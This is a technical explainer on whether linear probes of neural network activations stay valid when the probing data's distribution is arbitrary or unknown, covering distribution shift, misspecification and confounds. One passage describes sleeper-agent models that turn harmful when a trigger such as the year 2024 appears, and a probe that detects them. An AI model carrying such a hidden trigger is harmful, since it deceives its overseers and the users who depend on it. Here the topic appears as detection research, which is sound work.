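# Whether probing conclusions hold when the distribution of the probing data is arbitrary or unknown

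## What a probe is and what is concluded from it

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activity to find out what the network represents. The network, here called the model, stays fixed. It turns each input, or stimulus (such as an image, sentence or conversation), into vectors of numbers, each called an activation, or representation, of that stimulus. If a simple classifier can separate true sentences from false ones by their activations alone, researchers usually conclude that the model has some representation of truth. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the method to 2015 studies that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors, and to a parallel 2016 proposal in computer vision. Researchers now also use probes to detect behavior such as deception.

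Researchers train a probe on labelled stimuli, called the probing dataset or the observations. They later apply the probe, or a conclusion drawn from it, to stimuli called the queries. Each set has a stimulus distribution, which is how often each kind of stimulus occurs in it. In practice, the observations are whatever the researchers managed to collect, and their distribution often goes unstated. How much this matters depends on what the researchers conclude from the probe.

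### One experiment, step by step

The running example is a probe for whether a statement is true. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) used 1,594 statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true and half false, from a collection that Marks and Tegmark built for *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). They ran each statement through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model with 32 layers, and recorded the activation at the closing full stop in each layer, a vector of 4,096 numbers. Each position in such a model receives information only from itself and earlier positions, so only the last position can hold information about the whole sentence. They trained a probe for each layer on 1,116 of the statements and kept the other 478 for testing.

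The probe has the logistic form

$$p(y = 1 \mid \tilde{h}) = \sigma(w \cdot \tilde{h}), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

where $\tilde{h}$ is the activation minus the average activation of the training statements, $w$ is a vector of 4,096 weights, and $y = 1$ stands for "true". The probe multiplies each number in the activation by its weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability. A sum of 0 gives 0.5 and a sum of 2 gives 0.88. Training adjusts $w$ to minimise the average cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the probe assigns to the correct label. Geometrically, $w$ is a direction in the space of activations, and the sum measures how far an activation lies along it.

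The simplest measure of success is accuracy, the share of test statements that fall on the right side of a cut-off, usually 0.5. Poulis and colleagues instead used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so it needs no cut-off. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value near 0 means the probe separates the two classes almost perfectly but with the labels reversed. On the 478 held-out statements, the AUROC was close to 1 from layer 4 onward.

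Held-out statements are necessary because a probe with 4,096 weights can fit almost any labelling of 1,116 statements, including random labels. Splitting the data at random is standard. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) split its question-and-answer pairs 80 to 20, and *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) split its statements in the same ratio. Such a split tests the probe on new draws from the same source. Because the statements are assigned at random, any regularity in the collection, such as a fixed sentence template or the absence of the word "not", is present in both parts.

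Poulis and colleagues also applied their probes to negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10 the AUROC was about 0, which means the probes ranked false statements above true ones. In the middle layers, probes trained on the same affirmative statements handled negation well. The held-out score was near its maximum in both groups of layers, so it could not be used to tell which probes fail on negation.

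### What a successful probe shows

Belinkov writes the result of a probing experiment as $\text{PERF}(g, f, \mathcal{D}_O, \mathcal{D}_P)$, where $g$ is the probe, $f$ the model, $\mathcal{D}_O$ the model's training data and $\mathcal{D}_P$ the probing dataset. The score depends on all four, so a different $\mathcal{D}_P$ can give a different score for the same model. Belinkov noted in 2021 that few studies had looked at the effect of the probing dataset's size and composition.

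*Designing and Interpreting Probes* (Hewitt, 2019) makes the same dependence part of the hypothesis. The claim that a model has learned a property is too broad to test, so probing tests a narrower one. It tests whether a function from a given family, trained in a specific way on a specific dataset, can use features of the representation to predict the property on held-out examples, and whether it does so better than with a baseline representation. In the running example, the function family is linear, the training method is logistic regression, and the dataset is 1,116 affirmative statements about cities and countries. A claim that leaves out the dataset is broader than the one the experiment tested.

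Researchers draw three conclusions from such a result, and each needs different evidence.

The most modest conclusion is that the concept can be decoded, meaning that a linear function can recover the label from the activations. A good score on held-out data supports this for the distribution tested, provided that the baseline scores lower. It did not in a case Hewitt gives, where a small neural network predicted parts of speech with 97.0% accuracy from the second layer of ELMo, an early language model, and with 97.1% accuracy from a random baseline representation.

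Baseline scores also vary with the dataset. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained classifiers only on the character and word sequences of Marks and Tegmark's true/false datasets. Within a single dataset, these classifiers mostly stayed near chance, but they reached 0.97 to 0.99 on statements of the form "x is larger than y" or "x is smaller than y", because the wording of the numbers largely predicts the answer. A probe score of 0.98 on those two datasets therefore shows little about the model, since a classifier can score about as high from the text alone. Low accuracy is also ambiguous, because it can mean that the information is absent or only that the probe is too simple to extract it, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out.

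A stronger conclusion is that the concept lies along the probe's direction $w$, so that $w$ is the model's "truth direction". Decoding alone does not establish this conclusion. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, fed two hidden quantities through a network with random, untrained weights. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered both quantities almost perfectly, but predicting the activations from the quantities explained only about 20% of the variance. In a trained network of 1,024 units, with a penalty on large weights, it explained 99%. Linear decoding worked in both networks, but the decoded quantities were the main directions of the representation only in the trained one.

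There is not always a single direction to find. *Inference-Time Intervention* trained a second truth probe at right angles to the first, and it still beat chance. The direction also depends on how the stimuli are worded. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) built directions for whether a model registers that it is being tested, by subtracting average activations on ordinary prompts from those on prompts that announce a test. Two directions built from different tasks with the same framing had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means identical. When the tasks were identical but the framings differed, the similarity was 0.37, an angle of roughly 68 degrees.

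Interventions give more direct evidence about whether a model uses a direction. Marks and Tegmark added probe directions to the activations of false statements and measured how far the model's answer moved towards "true", on a scale where 0 is no effect and 1 is a complete switch. They compared the logistic direction with the difference between the average activations of true and false statements. When both directions came from the city statements, the logistic direction scored 0.13 in the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model and the difference of averages scored 0.77, although the two kinds of probe classified the test statements about equally well. Probes with similar accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how strongly their directions affect the model's answers.

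The most practically important conclusion is that the probe will detect the concept in stimuli unlike those in the probing dataset. This conclusion can be badly wrong, as the reversed scores on negated statements show, but it can also hold. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger, such as the year 2024 in the prompt, sets off harmful behaviour. MacDiarmid's team built a detector from pairs of prompts in which the assistant answers "yes" or "no" to a question such as whether it is doing something dangerous. The pairs contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, but the detector recognised triggered inputs with an AUROC above 0.99.

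That success does not establish the claim about direction. MacDiarmid and colleagues attributed the result to the large gap between triggered and ordinary activations, which can be separated along many directions. A probe can therefore detect the difference even when no direction is special. It can also decode held-out data successfully and still fail at detection on other data. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists claiming generality from a single distribution among the common overclaims in interpretability research.

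### Where the stimuli come from

When a researcher picks the stimuli by hand, the distribution is known but arbitrary. Marks and Tegmark wrote simple, uncontroversial statements that their models were very likely to understand, with one template and one topic per dataset. This removes many distractions, but the resulting frequencies match nothing outside the dataset. The concept being probed doesn't determine which stimuli to use, either. Noël observes that "a prompt that announces an evaluation" describes a large family of prompts, and the method has no rule for picking one.

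Stimuli of unknown origin raise a different problem. Marks and Tegmark also tested on collections adapted from earlier work, including one of 31,960 factual claims, and found that some of the statements were ambiguous, malformed or controversial. Someone who reuses such a collection may not know which kinds of statement it over-represents or what other regularities accompany the labels. A random split still gives a valid estimate of performance on new draws from that source, but nobody can say what population of statements the source represents.

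The queries can also come from a different distribution than the observations, even when every observation has a documented origin. Statisticians call such queries out-of-distribution (OOD). The negated city statements are an example, as are the conversations a detector is applied to after deployment.

### Covariate shift and conditional shift

Observations and queries can differ in two ways, with different consequences for a probe. In covariate shift, the frequency $p(a)$ of an activation $a$ changes, but the probability $p(y \mid a)$ of label $y$ given that activation stays the same. In conditional shift, $p(y \mid a)$ changes.

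For example, suppose a probe uses a single feature of the activation, and this feature is high when a statement's city and country are closely associated and low otherwise. Among the observations, 95% of statements with a high value are true, and 70% of those with a low value are false. The best available rule is then to call a statement true if the feature is high and false if it is low. If half the statements have a high value, this rule is right 82.5% of the time.

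If the queries come from a source where only a fifth of the statements have a high value, but the percentages of true and false statements at each value are unchanged, this is covariate shift. Accuracy drops to 75%, but the rule is still the best one. If the queries are instead the negations of the original statements, a high value means that the statement is probably false. For example, "The city of Paris is not in France" is false, although Paris and France are closely associated. Only 5% of statements with a high value are now true. This is conditional shift, and the same rule is right 17.5% of the time.

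A drop in a probe's score does not by itself show that the representation has become worse. Garg measured an example in small networks trained to pool the results of several studies. After the data shifted, the variance explained by a probe for one of the statistics needed for pooling fell from 64% to 40%. But the most that any predictor could explain from the input also fell, from 82% to 47%. Both before and after the shift, the probe recovered about four fifths of the margin between what simple inputs explained and that maximum.

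Terminology varies. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, illustrates covariate shift with a classifier that learns cats and dogs from photographs and is then applied to cartoons. Many authors call a change in $p(y \mid a)$ "concept shift". *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) gives the example of a threshold that moves, so that some examples that used to count as positive no longer do, and notes that no method can be robust to arbitrary changes of this kind without new labels. *GeSS* (2023), a benchmark for scientific data, uses "conditional shift" for changes in how features are distributed given the label, which is different from concept shift.

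The two kinds of shift are easy to separate in the example because it has one feature with two values, but they can be hard to tell apart with all 4,096 numbers. The activations may also reflect the word "not", in which case negated statements can fall in a region where no affirmative statement fell. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that the usual definition of a change in $p(y \mid a)$ does not apply in such a region, because without observations there is no original chance of a label to compare with the new one. The paper's alternative pairs queries mostly with nearby observations and measures how much the label distributions differ within the pairs. This measure is well defined, but computing it requires labels for the queries, which the user of a probe usually lacks.

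*Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing* (Wang, Ku and colleagues, 2023) makes no assumptions about the distribution of stimuli, in either the observations or the queries. Its probe is Bayesian and yields a distribution over possible classifiers, along with a measure of how much the observations reveal about each query. Earlier information-theoretic accounts treat a stimulus and its activation as random variables, so what a probe measures is defined relative to some distribution. Wang and colleagues treat both as deterministic, which lets a researcher probe with any stimuli. They do assume that one fixed function gives the probability of a positive label for every activation, which rules out conditional shift between observations and queries. They leave "distributionally robust probing" to future work. It remains open which conclusions from a probe still hold when the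 queries come from a different source than the observations.

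## Why the fitted probe depends on where the stimuli fall

In the covariate-shift example, the best rule stayed the same when the frequencies changed because the feature had only two values. A line can pass through any two points, so a linear probe can match the chance of "true" at both values exactly, however often each one occurs. Real activations take many values in thousands of dimensions, and a linear probe usually cannot match the chance of the label at all of them. Fitting then gives up accuracy where stimuli are rare to gain it where they are common, so a different stimulus distribution gives a different probe.

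The distribution also matters when the stimuli's activations never vary along some direction. The fitting method, rather than the data, then determines the probe's weight in that direction.

### The best line through a curve

The effect of a curve is easiest to see in least squares, which fits a linear function by minimising the average squared error. Let $X$ be the vector of features with a constant 1 in front, so that one of the weights serves as the intercept. Let $Y$ be the response, such as a label coded as 0 or 1, and let $P$ be the joint distribution of the two. With unlimited data from $P$, least squares arrives at the weights

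$$\beta(P) = \arg\min_{\beta} E[(Y - \beta' X)^2] = E[XX']^{-1}\, E[XY].$$

The matrix $E[XX']$ contains the average products of the features with one another, and $E[XY]$ contains their average products with the response, both taken over the stimulus distribution. Replacing $Y$ with its mean at each point, $\mu(x) = E[Y \mid X = x]$, leaves $E[XY]$ unchanged. The weights therefore depend on the mean response and the distribution of $X$, but not on the noise around the mean.

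*Models as Approximations, Part I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) builds on 1980 work by the econometrician Halbert White. It proves that, among distributions with the same mean response $\mu$, the weights $\beta(P)$ depend on the distribution of $X$ if and only if $\mu$ is nonlinear.

If $\mu(x) = \beta_0' x$, then $E[XY] = E[XX']\beta_0$, and multiplying by the inverse of $E[XX']$ gives $\beta(P) = \beta_0$ for every distribution $P$. If $\mu$ is a curve in one feature and half of the stimuli fall at each of two points, the best-fitting line passes through the curve at both points. Some other pair of points must give a different line, because otherwise the curve would be straight. With $p$ features, the same argument uses $p + 1$ points.

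### An example without noise

Suppose that $y = x^2$ and that $x$ is uniform on $[a, b]$. Write $x = m + u$, where $m = (a+b)/2$ is the midpoint. Then $y = m^2 + 2mu + u^2$. The term $u^2$ has no linear trend because it is symmetric around the midpoint, so the best-fitting line has slope $2m = a + b$.

| Interval | Best line | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| $[0, 1]$ | $x - 1/6$ | 94% |
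| $[1, 2]$ | $3x - 13/6$ | 99% |
| $[-1, 1]$ | $1/3$ | 0% |
| $[-2, -1]$ | $-3x - 13/6$ | 99% |

The function is the same in every row, but the fitted slope is 1, 3, 0 or −3. On $[-1, 1]$ the fitted line is flat, although $x$ determines $y$ completely. The line fitted on $[0, 1]$ explains 94% of the variance there, so a held-out test on that interval would look good. On $[1, 2]$ the same line has an average squared error of 1.34, compared with 0.76 for always guessing the mean of $y$ there.

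More data does not remove the difference. As the sample grows, the fitted slope approaches 1 for points from $[0, 1]$ and 3 for points from $[1, 2]$. With $n$ random points, the slope typically lies within about $0.32/\sqrt{n}$ of its limit, a distance of about 0.03 for 100 points and 0.003 for 10,000. The confidence intervals therefore shrink around two different numbers, and a Bayesian posterior would narrow in the same way.

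The slope varies between samples even though $y$ contains no noise because, as Buja and colleagues show, different random draws of $x$ cover different parts of the curve. They also point out that a narrow range can make the curve look straight. On $[1, 1.1]$ the best line has slope 2.1 and explains more than 99.9% of the variance, so almost no test on that interval would reject a linear relation.

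A researcher who tests the probe on the same interval is right that $y$ can be decoded there. But the slope depends on both the function and the interval, so it does not support a claim about the function alone or about other intervals.

### Why statistics courses treat the inputs as fixed

Many statistics courses treat the inputs of a regression, called regressors, as fixed numbers and only the responses as random. This seems to make their distribution irrelevant. The justification is a property called ancillarity. A regression model with parameter $\theta$ describes how the response depends on the input, so the probability of a data point factors into

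$$p(y, x; \theta) = p(y \mid x; \theta)\, p(x).$$

A statistician compares two candidate values of $\theta$ by taking the ratio of the probabilities they give to the data. The factor $p(x)$ appears in both probabilities and cancels. The inputs alone therefore carry no information about $\theta$, and the statistician can analyze the data as if someone had chosen the inputs in advance.

Measuring a spring's stiffness is a physical analogy. If the spring's extension is proportional to the weight hanging from it, an experimenter can measure its stiffness with any set of weights, and the choice affects only the precision. If the spring becomes stiffer as it stretches, light and heavy weights give different measurements, so "the stiffness" has no single value unless the experimenter specifies the weights.

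The same thing happens in a misspecified regression, meaning one whose model is wrong. The factor $p(x)$ still cancels in the ratio, but $\theta$ no longer has a true value. The fitted value is the one that gives the best approximation on average, and that average depends on $p(x)$. Buja and colleagues write that "it is the regressor distribution that affects the parameters".

*Assumption Lean Regression* (Berk, Buja and colleagues, 2018) describes how this can mislead an analyst. Suppose that income depends on education through the same curve for women and men, but the two groups have different levels of education. Straight lines fitted to each group then have different slopes. The analyst may conclude that education affects income differently for women and men, when the groups differ only in how much education they have.

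A similar mistake is possible with probes. If a truth probe trained on statements about cities has a different direction from one trained on statements about chemistry, the model may represent truth differently in the two domains, or the two datasets may sample different parts of a single curved relation between activations and truth. With one feature, a plot would show the curve, but Berk and colleagues warn that diagnosis becomes nearly impossible when features outnumber observations, as they usually do in probing.

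### From least squares to logistic probes

A logistic probe is correctly specified if the true log-odds are a linear function of the activation. The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of a positive label to the probability of a negative one.

Buja, Berk and colleagues (2016), in *Models as Approximations — Part II*, extend the result to regressions of almost any kind. They turn the proposition into a definition: a fitted quantity is "well-specified" if it does not depend on the distribution of the inputs. For a logistic probe with unlimited data, the weights $\beta$ solve

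$$E\big[\,(p(X) - \sigma(\beta' X))\, X\,\big] = 0,$$

where $p(x)$ is the true chance of a positive label and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If the log-odds are linear, one value of $\beta$ makes the inner bracket zero at every $x$, and the averaging makes no difference. Otherwise the probe's probability is too high at some points and too low at others. The errors only have to cancel on average, and how they cancel depends on how often each point occurs.

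For example, negating a statement changes the chance of "true" from 95% to 5% when the city and country are closely associated, and from 30% to 70% when they are not. Suppose that the activations have one feature for association and another for the word "not", and that half of the statements with "not" and half of those without it have a close association. A logistic probe gives each feature a weight and adds the results, so it cannot make association raise the chance of "true" in statements without "not" and lower it in statements with "not".

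The weight on association then depends on the mixture. It is 3.79 if no statements are negated, 1.80 if a fifth are, 0 if half are, and −3.79 if all are. When half the statements are negated, the probe is right 62.5% of the time, while a rule that combined the two features properly would be right 82.5% of the time. The chance of "true" given both features is the same in every mixture, so changing the mixture is pure covariate shift. When association was the only feature, moving to negated statements was a conditional shift. The kind of shift therefore depends on what the activations contain.

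The proportion of positive labels is another part of the distribution that researchers often choose freely. Fithian and Hastie (2013), in *Local case-control sampling*, analysed balancing the classes by keeping all the rare positives and only some of the negatives. This adds the same constant to the log-odds at every point. If the true log-odds are linear, only the intercept changes, and subtracting the constant restores it.

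If the log-odds are not linear, balancing the classes can reverse a conclusion. In Fithian and Hastie's invented example, half the population eats oatmeal and a tenth has a family history of a rare disease. Oatmeal lowers the log-odds of disease by 5 for people without a family history and raises them by 3 for people with one. A logistic regression with one weight for each factor gives oatmeal a weight of +1.4 in the full population, so oatmeal appears harmful. The weight becomes −0.83, and oatmeal appears protective, when the regression is fitted to equal numbers of sick and healthy people.

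The reversal occurs because logistic regression fits most closely where the probability is near one half, since a small change in log-odds changes the probability most there. In the full population, people without a family history almost never fall ill, so errors in their log-odds add little to the loss. Balancing raises everyone's log-odds, and the larger group then has the most influence on the fit.

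Probing datasets are often balanced by design, as the city statements were, but a detector trained on them may later monitor conversations in which the concept is rare. Correcting the intercept for this difference in frequency is enough only if the probe is correctly specified.

### Directions along which the stimuli do not vary

The proposition about curves assumes that $E[XX']$ has an inverse. It has none if some feature or combination of features is constant across the stimuli. Suppose the training activations do not vary along a direction $u$. After centring, $u \cdot \tilde{h} = 0$ for every stimulus, so for any number $c$ the probes $w$ and $w + cu$ give identical scores on the whole dataset and have the same training loss. On a query whose centred activation has a nonzero component along $u$, their scores differ by $c\,(u \cdot \tilde{h})$, which can be arbitrarily large.

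In the negation example, a dataset of affirmative statements leaves the weight of the "not" feature undetermined. More affirmative statements do not help.

Other directions are undetermined only because the dataset is small. The city probe had 4,096 weights and 1,116 training statements. After centring, 1,116 activations can vary along at most 1,115 independent directions, so there are at least 2,981 along which they do not vary. More statements from the same source would reduce this number, but only by adding directions along which the source varies.

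The fitting method sets the probe's weights in directions where the stimuli don't determine them. *Direction Matters*, a 2020 paper on gradient descent, explains how this happens in linear regression. Each training step adds a multiple of some training inputs to the weights, so training cannot change the weights in directions at right angles to all the inputs. In those directions the weights keep their starting values, usually zero. Logistic regression uses steps of the same form. A penalty on large weights (regularisation) also sets these weights to zero. In a Bayesian probe with a standard Gaussian prior, which is the same in every direction, the data do not change the uncertainty about them.

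A weight of zero is a sensible default, but it doesn't show that the direction is irrelevant. A probe with zero weight on "not" scores a negated statement as if the word were absent.

The fitting method also affects the probe along directions in which the stimuli do vary. With more dimensions than examples, infinitely many directions can classify the training data perfectly. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) notes that some of them generalise well and others do not. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent on unregularised logistic regression approaches the direction with the widest gap between the two classes. The approach is very slow, so the probe's direction can keep changing long after the training error has reached zero.

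Regularisation can change the direction of a probe even when the true relation is linear. In least squares with a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on the squared weights, the weight of a feature with variance $v$ is multiplied by $v/(v + \lambda)$ if the features are uncorrelated. Suppose two features both have a true weight of 1, and $\lambda = 0.1$. If their variances are 1 and 0.01, the fitted weights are 0.91 and 0.09. Swapping the variances swaps the fitted weights, so the two probes are 79 degrees apart even though both datasets follow the same linear rule.

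The strength of a penalty also depends on the scale of the activations. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared directions of the form

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1} \Delta\mu,$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the average activations of the two classes and $\Sigma_W$ describes how activations vary within a class. They had fewer examples than dimensions, so $\Sigma_W$ had no inverse and they needed a positive $\lambda$. A large $\lambda$ gives the plain difference of averages, and a smaller one corrects for the variation within classes. The average variance per dimension was about 0.01 in a LLaMA model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in a Gemma model. Setting $\lambda = 1$ in both would therefore give nearly the plain difference of averages in LLaMA and a very weak penalty in Gemma.

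Language model activations often vary little along many directions. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) measured the activations of six models on prompts containing worked examples. Of roughly 5,000 dimensions, 30 directions accounted for 40% to 90% of the variability. Activations vary little along most of the remaining directions, so a penalty strongly affects the probe's weights on them.

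Directions with little variance can still matter to the model. When *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) kept only the 32 highest-variance directions in the final layer of the language model GPT-2 small, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 29.3 to 269. The experiment tested next-word prediction, so it doesn't show whether the removed directions matter for any particular concept.

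### When the distribution affects only precision

As the data grow, a logistic probe converges to the same fit under any stimulus distribution if the log-odds are linear in the activations everywhere, the stimuli vary in every direction, and the influence of the penalty fades. A researcher could then use arbitrary stimuli and still recover the right direction.

Sadeghi and Becker describe a standard case in which the activations in each class follow a Gaussian distribution, with different means but the same covariance $\Sigma$. The quadratic terms in the log-odds then cancel, and the probe's direction is $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$, where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the means. If the covariances differ, the quadratic terms remain and the probe is misspecified. Fithian and Hastie simulated two such classes and found that the boundary between them moved substantially when they balanced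 the data.

Even in the favourable case, the distribution affects precision. In least squares with constant noise of standard deviation $s$ and uncorrelated features, the standard error of a weight is about $s/\sqrt{nv}$, where $n$ is the number of stimuli and $v$ is the feature's variance. A feature with a hundredth of the variance needs a hundred times as many stimuli for the same precision. The probe's prediction error also grows for queries far out along the feature, because any error in the weight is multiplied by that distance.

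A high probe score does not show that the favourable case holds. When the probe makes no errors, many directions may separate the classes equally well, so the data no longer identify a single one. Another reason for caution is that the untrained networks tested by Kutluozen and colleagues had to be much wider to match the trained one on out-of-distribution data than on familiar data.

Adding terms to the probe does not guarantee the favourable case either. With 4,096 features there are about 8.4 million squares and pairwise products, and including them all would still leave out the cubic terms. A researcher can partly check whether the relation is linear by giving some stimuli more weight and refitting the probe. If the direction changes by more than sampling error, the relation is not linear over the range tested. A stable direction does not show whether the relation is linear in regions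 that the stimuli do not reach.

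## When the probe reads a feature that merely accompanies the concept

Even a correctly specified probe can fail under conditional shift if it relies on a confound, a feature that accompanies the concept in the probing dataset but is not the concept. If the true statements in a dataset came from encyclopedias and the false ones from novels, a truth probe could score well by detecting encyclopedic style.

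### A confound in numbers

Suppose a concept $c$ and a confound $s$ each take the values +1 and −1 equally often, and they agree in 90% of the observations. The activation has two components. The first is $a_1 = c + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is standard normal noise independent of $s$. The second is $s$ itself.

By Bayes' rule, each component adds its own term to the log-odds that $c = +1$. The logarithm of the ratio between a normal density centred on +1 and one centred on −1 is $2a_1$. The confound adds or subtracts $\ln(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.2$, depending on its sign. The log-odds are therefore

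$$2a_1 + 2.2\,s.$$

This is linear, so a logistic probe can match it exactly, and no other probe does better on these observations. The probe is right 98.2% of the time when $c$ and $s$ agree, but only 46.1% of the time when they disagree, because the confound then slightly outweighs the average signal from the concept. If they agree in a share $q$ of the stimuli, overall accuracy is $0.982q + 0.461(1-q)$.

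| Probe | Agree in 90% | Agree in 50% | Agree in 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2a_1 + 2.2s$, fitted to the observations | 93% | 72% | 51% |
| $a_1$ alone | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| $s$ alone | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Best probe for each mixture | 93% | 84% | 93% |

The last row shows that the concept can still be decoded from every mixture. The fitted probe fails on the new mixtures because its direction is 48 degrees away from the axis that carries the concept.

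A random split does not reveal the problem, because $c$ and $s$ agree in about 90% of both the training and the test stimuli. A researcher who compared the first two probes on held-out data would choose the wrong one for later use, since the confounded probe scores 93% and the clean one 84%. The failure is visible in the roughly 10% of held-out stimuli where $c$ and $s$ disagree, but to find those stimuli, the researcher must suspect the confound and label it.

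This is conditional shift, because the same activation implies a different chance of the concept in each mixture. For general $q$, the log-odds are $2a_1 + \ln(q/(1-q))\,s$. If $a_1 = 0.5$ and $s = +1$, the chance that $c = +1$ is 96% when $c$ and $s$ agree in 90% of stimuli, 73% when they are unrelated and 23% when they agree in 10%. More observations from the original source only bring the probe's weight on $s$ closer to 2.2. The probe's probabilities are also a poor warning. In the 10% mixture, the probe gives its chosen label an average probability of about 79% but is right 51% of the time.

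### Why a probe uses a confound it does not need

In this example the confound improves accuracy on the observations, so a well-fitted probe has to use it. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can give weight to a confound even when the concept's own features classify every training example correctly.

Their proof concerns the probe with the widest margin, meaning the largest distance between the decision boundary and the nearest training examples. Soudry and colleagues showed that unregularised logistic regression approaches this probe when the classes are separable. Suppose that a probe using only the concept's features makes no errors, and that the confound also has the right sign for the examples nearest to the probe's boundary. Tilting the probe slightly towards the confound then moves those examples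 further from the boundary. The other examples start further away, so a small enough tilt keeps them outside the original margin. The tilted probe therefore has a wider margin, so the widest-margin probe must use the confound.

Suppose the first coordinate of a two-dimensional representation carries the concept and the second carries the confound. Positive stimuli lie at $(1, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$, and negative stimuli at $(-1, -1)$ and $(-3, 1)$. A probe that uses only the first coordinate classifies all four correctly with a margin of 1. A probe that weights both coordinates equally also classifies them correctly, and its margin is 1.41, the widest possible. But this second probe misclassifies a positive query at $(1, -2)$, even though the query has the same concept coordinate as the training example at $(1, 1)$.

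The margin depends on where the stimuli lie, not on how many lie at each point. The result would be the same if only one stimulus in a thousand lay at $(1, 1)$ or $(-1, -1)$ and the confound disagreed with the concept for almost all stimuli. A low correlation between the confound and the concept therefore does not rule out the problem for probes of this kind.

### Detecting a concept that is absent

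A confound can also produce a good score when the activations do not contain the concept. Kumar and colleagues tested this with pairs of sentences from MultiNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence contradicts another. The concept was whether the second sentence contains a negation word such as "never" or "nobody". These words are more common when the sentences contradict each other.

They first trained the language model RoBERTa to detect contradictions, using only pairs without negation words, so that it did not need to represent negation for the task. They then trained probes for negation on datasets in which negation and contradiction were correlated to varying degrees. With no correlation, the probe's accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing. Accuracy rose steadily as the correlation increased, because the probe could use the model's representation of contradiction instead.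 A researcher who had only a strongly correlated dataset would have concluded that negation could be decoded.

When the representation did contain the concept, accuracy was about 94.5% without correlation and again rose with correlation. Part of a high score can therefore come from the confound even when the concept is present.

Confounded directions also undermine some interventions. One method for testing whether a model uses a concept deletes the probe's direction from the activations, trains a new probe on what remains, and repeats. If the model then does worse at its task, the researcher concludes that it was using the concept. Kumar and colleagues applied the method to classifiers they had trained not to use the concept. On MultiNLI, where the concept was negation, accuracy at detecting contradictions still fell to chance at every nonzero correlation between negation and contradiction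 that they tried. The deletions had also removed information about contradiction, so a researcher following the method would have wrongly concluded that the classifiers used negation.

To measure a probe's reliance on a known confound, they proposed a "spuriousness score". It compares the accuracies of the probe and a clean probe on the stimuli that break the correlation. They train the clean probe on data in which the confound has a single value. In the numerical example above, the two accuracies are 46% and 84%, so the score is $1 - 0.46/0.84 \approx 0.45$, where 0 would mean no loss. The score requires labels for the confound, so it cannot measure reliance on a feature nobody has thought of.

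### How much correlation does harm

Weaker correlations may do little damage. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated 382,459 training sentences with known tense, voice, sentiment and subject area, then repeated some of them to create correlations, for example between positive sentiment and science. They trained probes on two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and measured how closely the probes' scores followed the correct labels on separate sentences. The scores followed the labels about equally well up to a correlation of 0.5 and less well beyond it.

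The numerical example behaves similarly. When the correlation is 0.5, $c$ and $s$ agree in 75% of the observations, and the best probe is $2a_1 + 1.1s$. On queries where $s$ is unrelated to $c$, this probe is right 81% of the time, only three points less than $a_1$ alone. When the correlation is 0.8, $c$ and $s$ agree in 90% of the observations, and the best probe is twelve points less accurate than $a_1$ alone on such queries.

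A confound lowers a probe's accuracy most when the activations represent the concept weakly. If the noise in $a_1$ were half as large, the best probe for 90% agreement would be $8a_1 + 2.2s$. It would be right 96% of the time where $s$ is unrelated to $c$, and 93% of the time where they agree in only 10% of stimuli. Mueller and colleagues point out that if the correlation between $s$ and $c$ is 1, no amount of data can separate them without further assumptions.

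### Image probes trained without the concept

Researchers who study image classifiers often explain a model's predictions using a probe's direction, which they call a concept activation vector (CAV). In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested how much these directions depend on confounds by training probes on data that didn't contain the concept.

They probed ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, for 148 kinds of object, such as cars, dogs and buildings. For each object they trained an ordinary probe on 50 images that contained it and 50 that did not. They ran this probe on further images without the object and collected 50 that it wrongly classified as positive. Then they trained another probe with these false positives as its positive examples and called its direction a false-positive CAV. The false positives for "horse" contain no horses, but they may show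 the kind of field where horses usually stand.

On held-out images, half with the object and half without, the ordinary probes averaged 81% accuracy and the false-positive probes averaged 74%. The directions of the two probes for the same object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. The similarity between the ordinary probes' directions for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same rooms, was 0.44.

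The accuracies are strong evidence that a probe can score well without examples of its concept. The similarity is harder to interpret, because the ordinary probe selected the false positives and both probes had the same negative examples, so some resemblance follows from the procedure. Some false positives may also share real parts with the object, as a bus shares wheels with a car. Separately, the choice of negative examples can by itself change the conclusions drawn from a probe.

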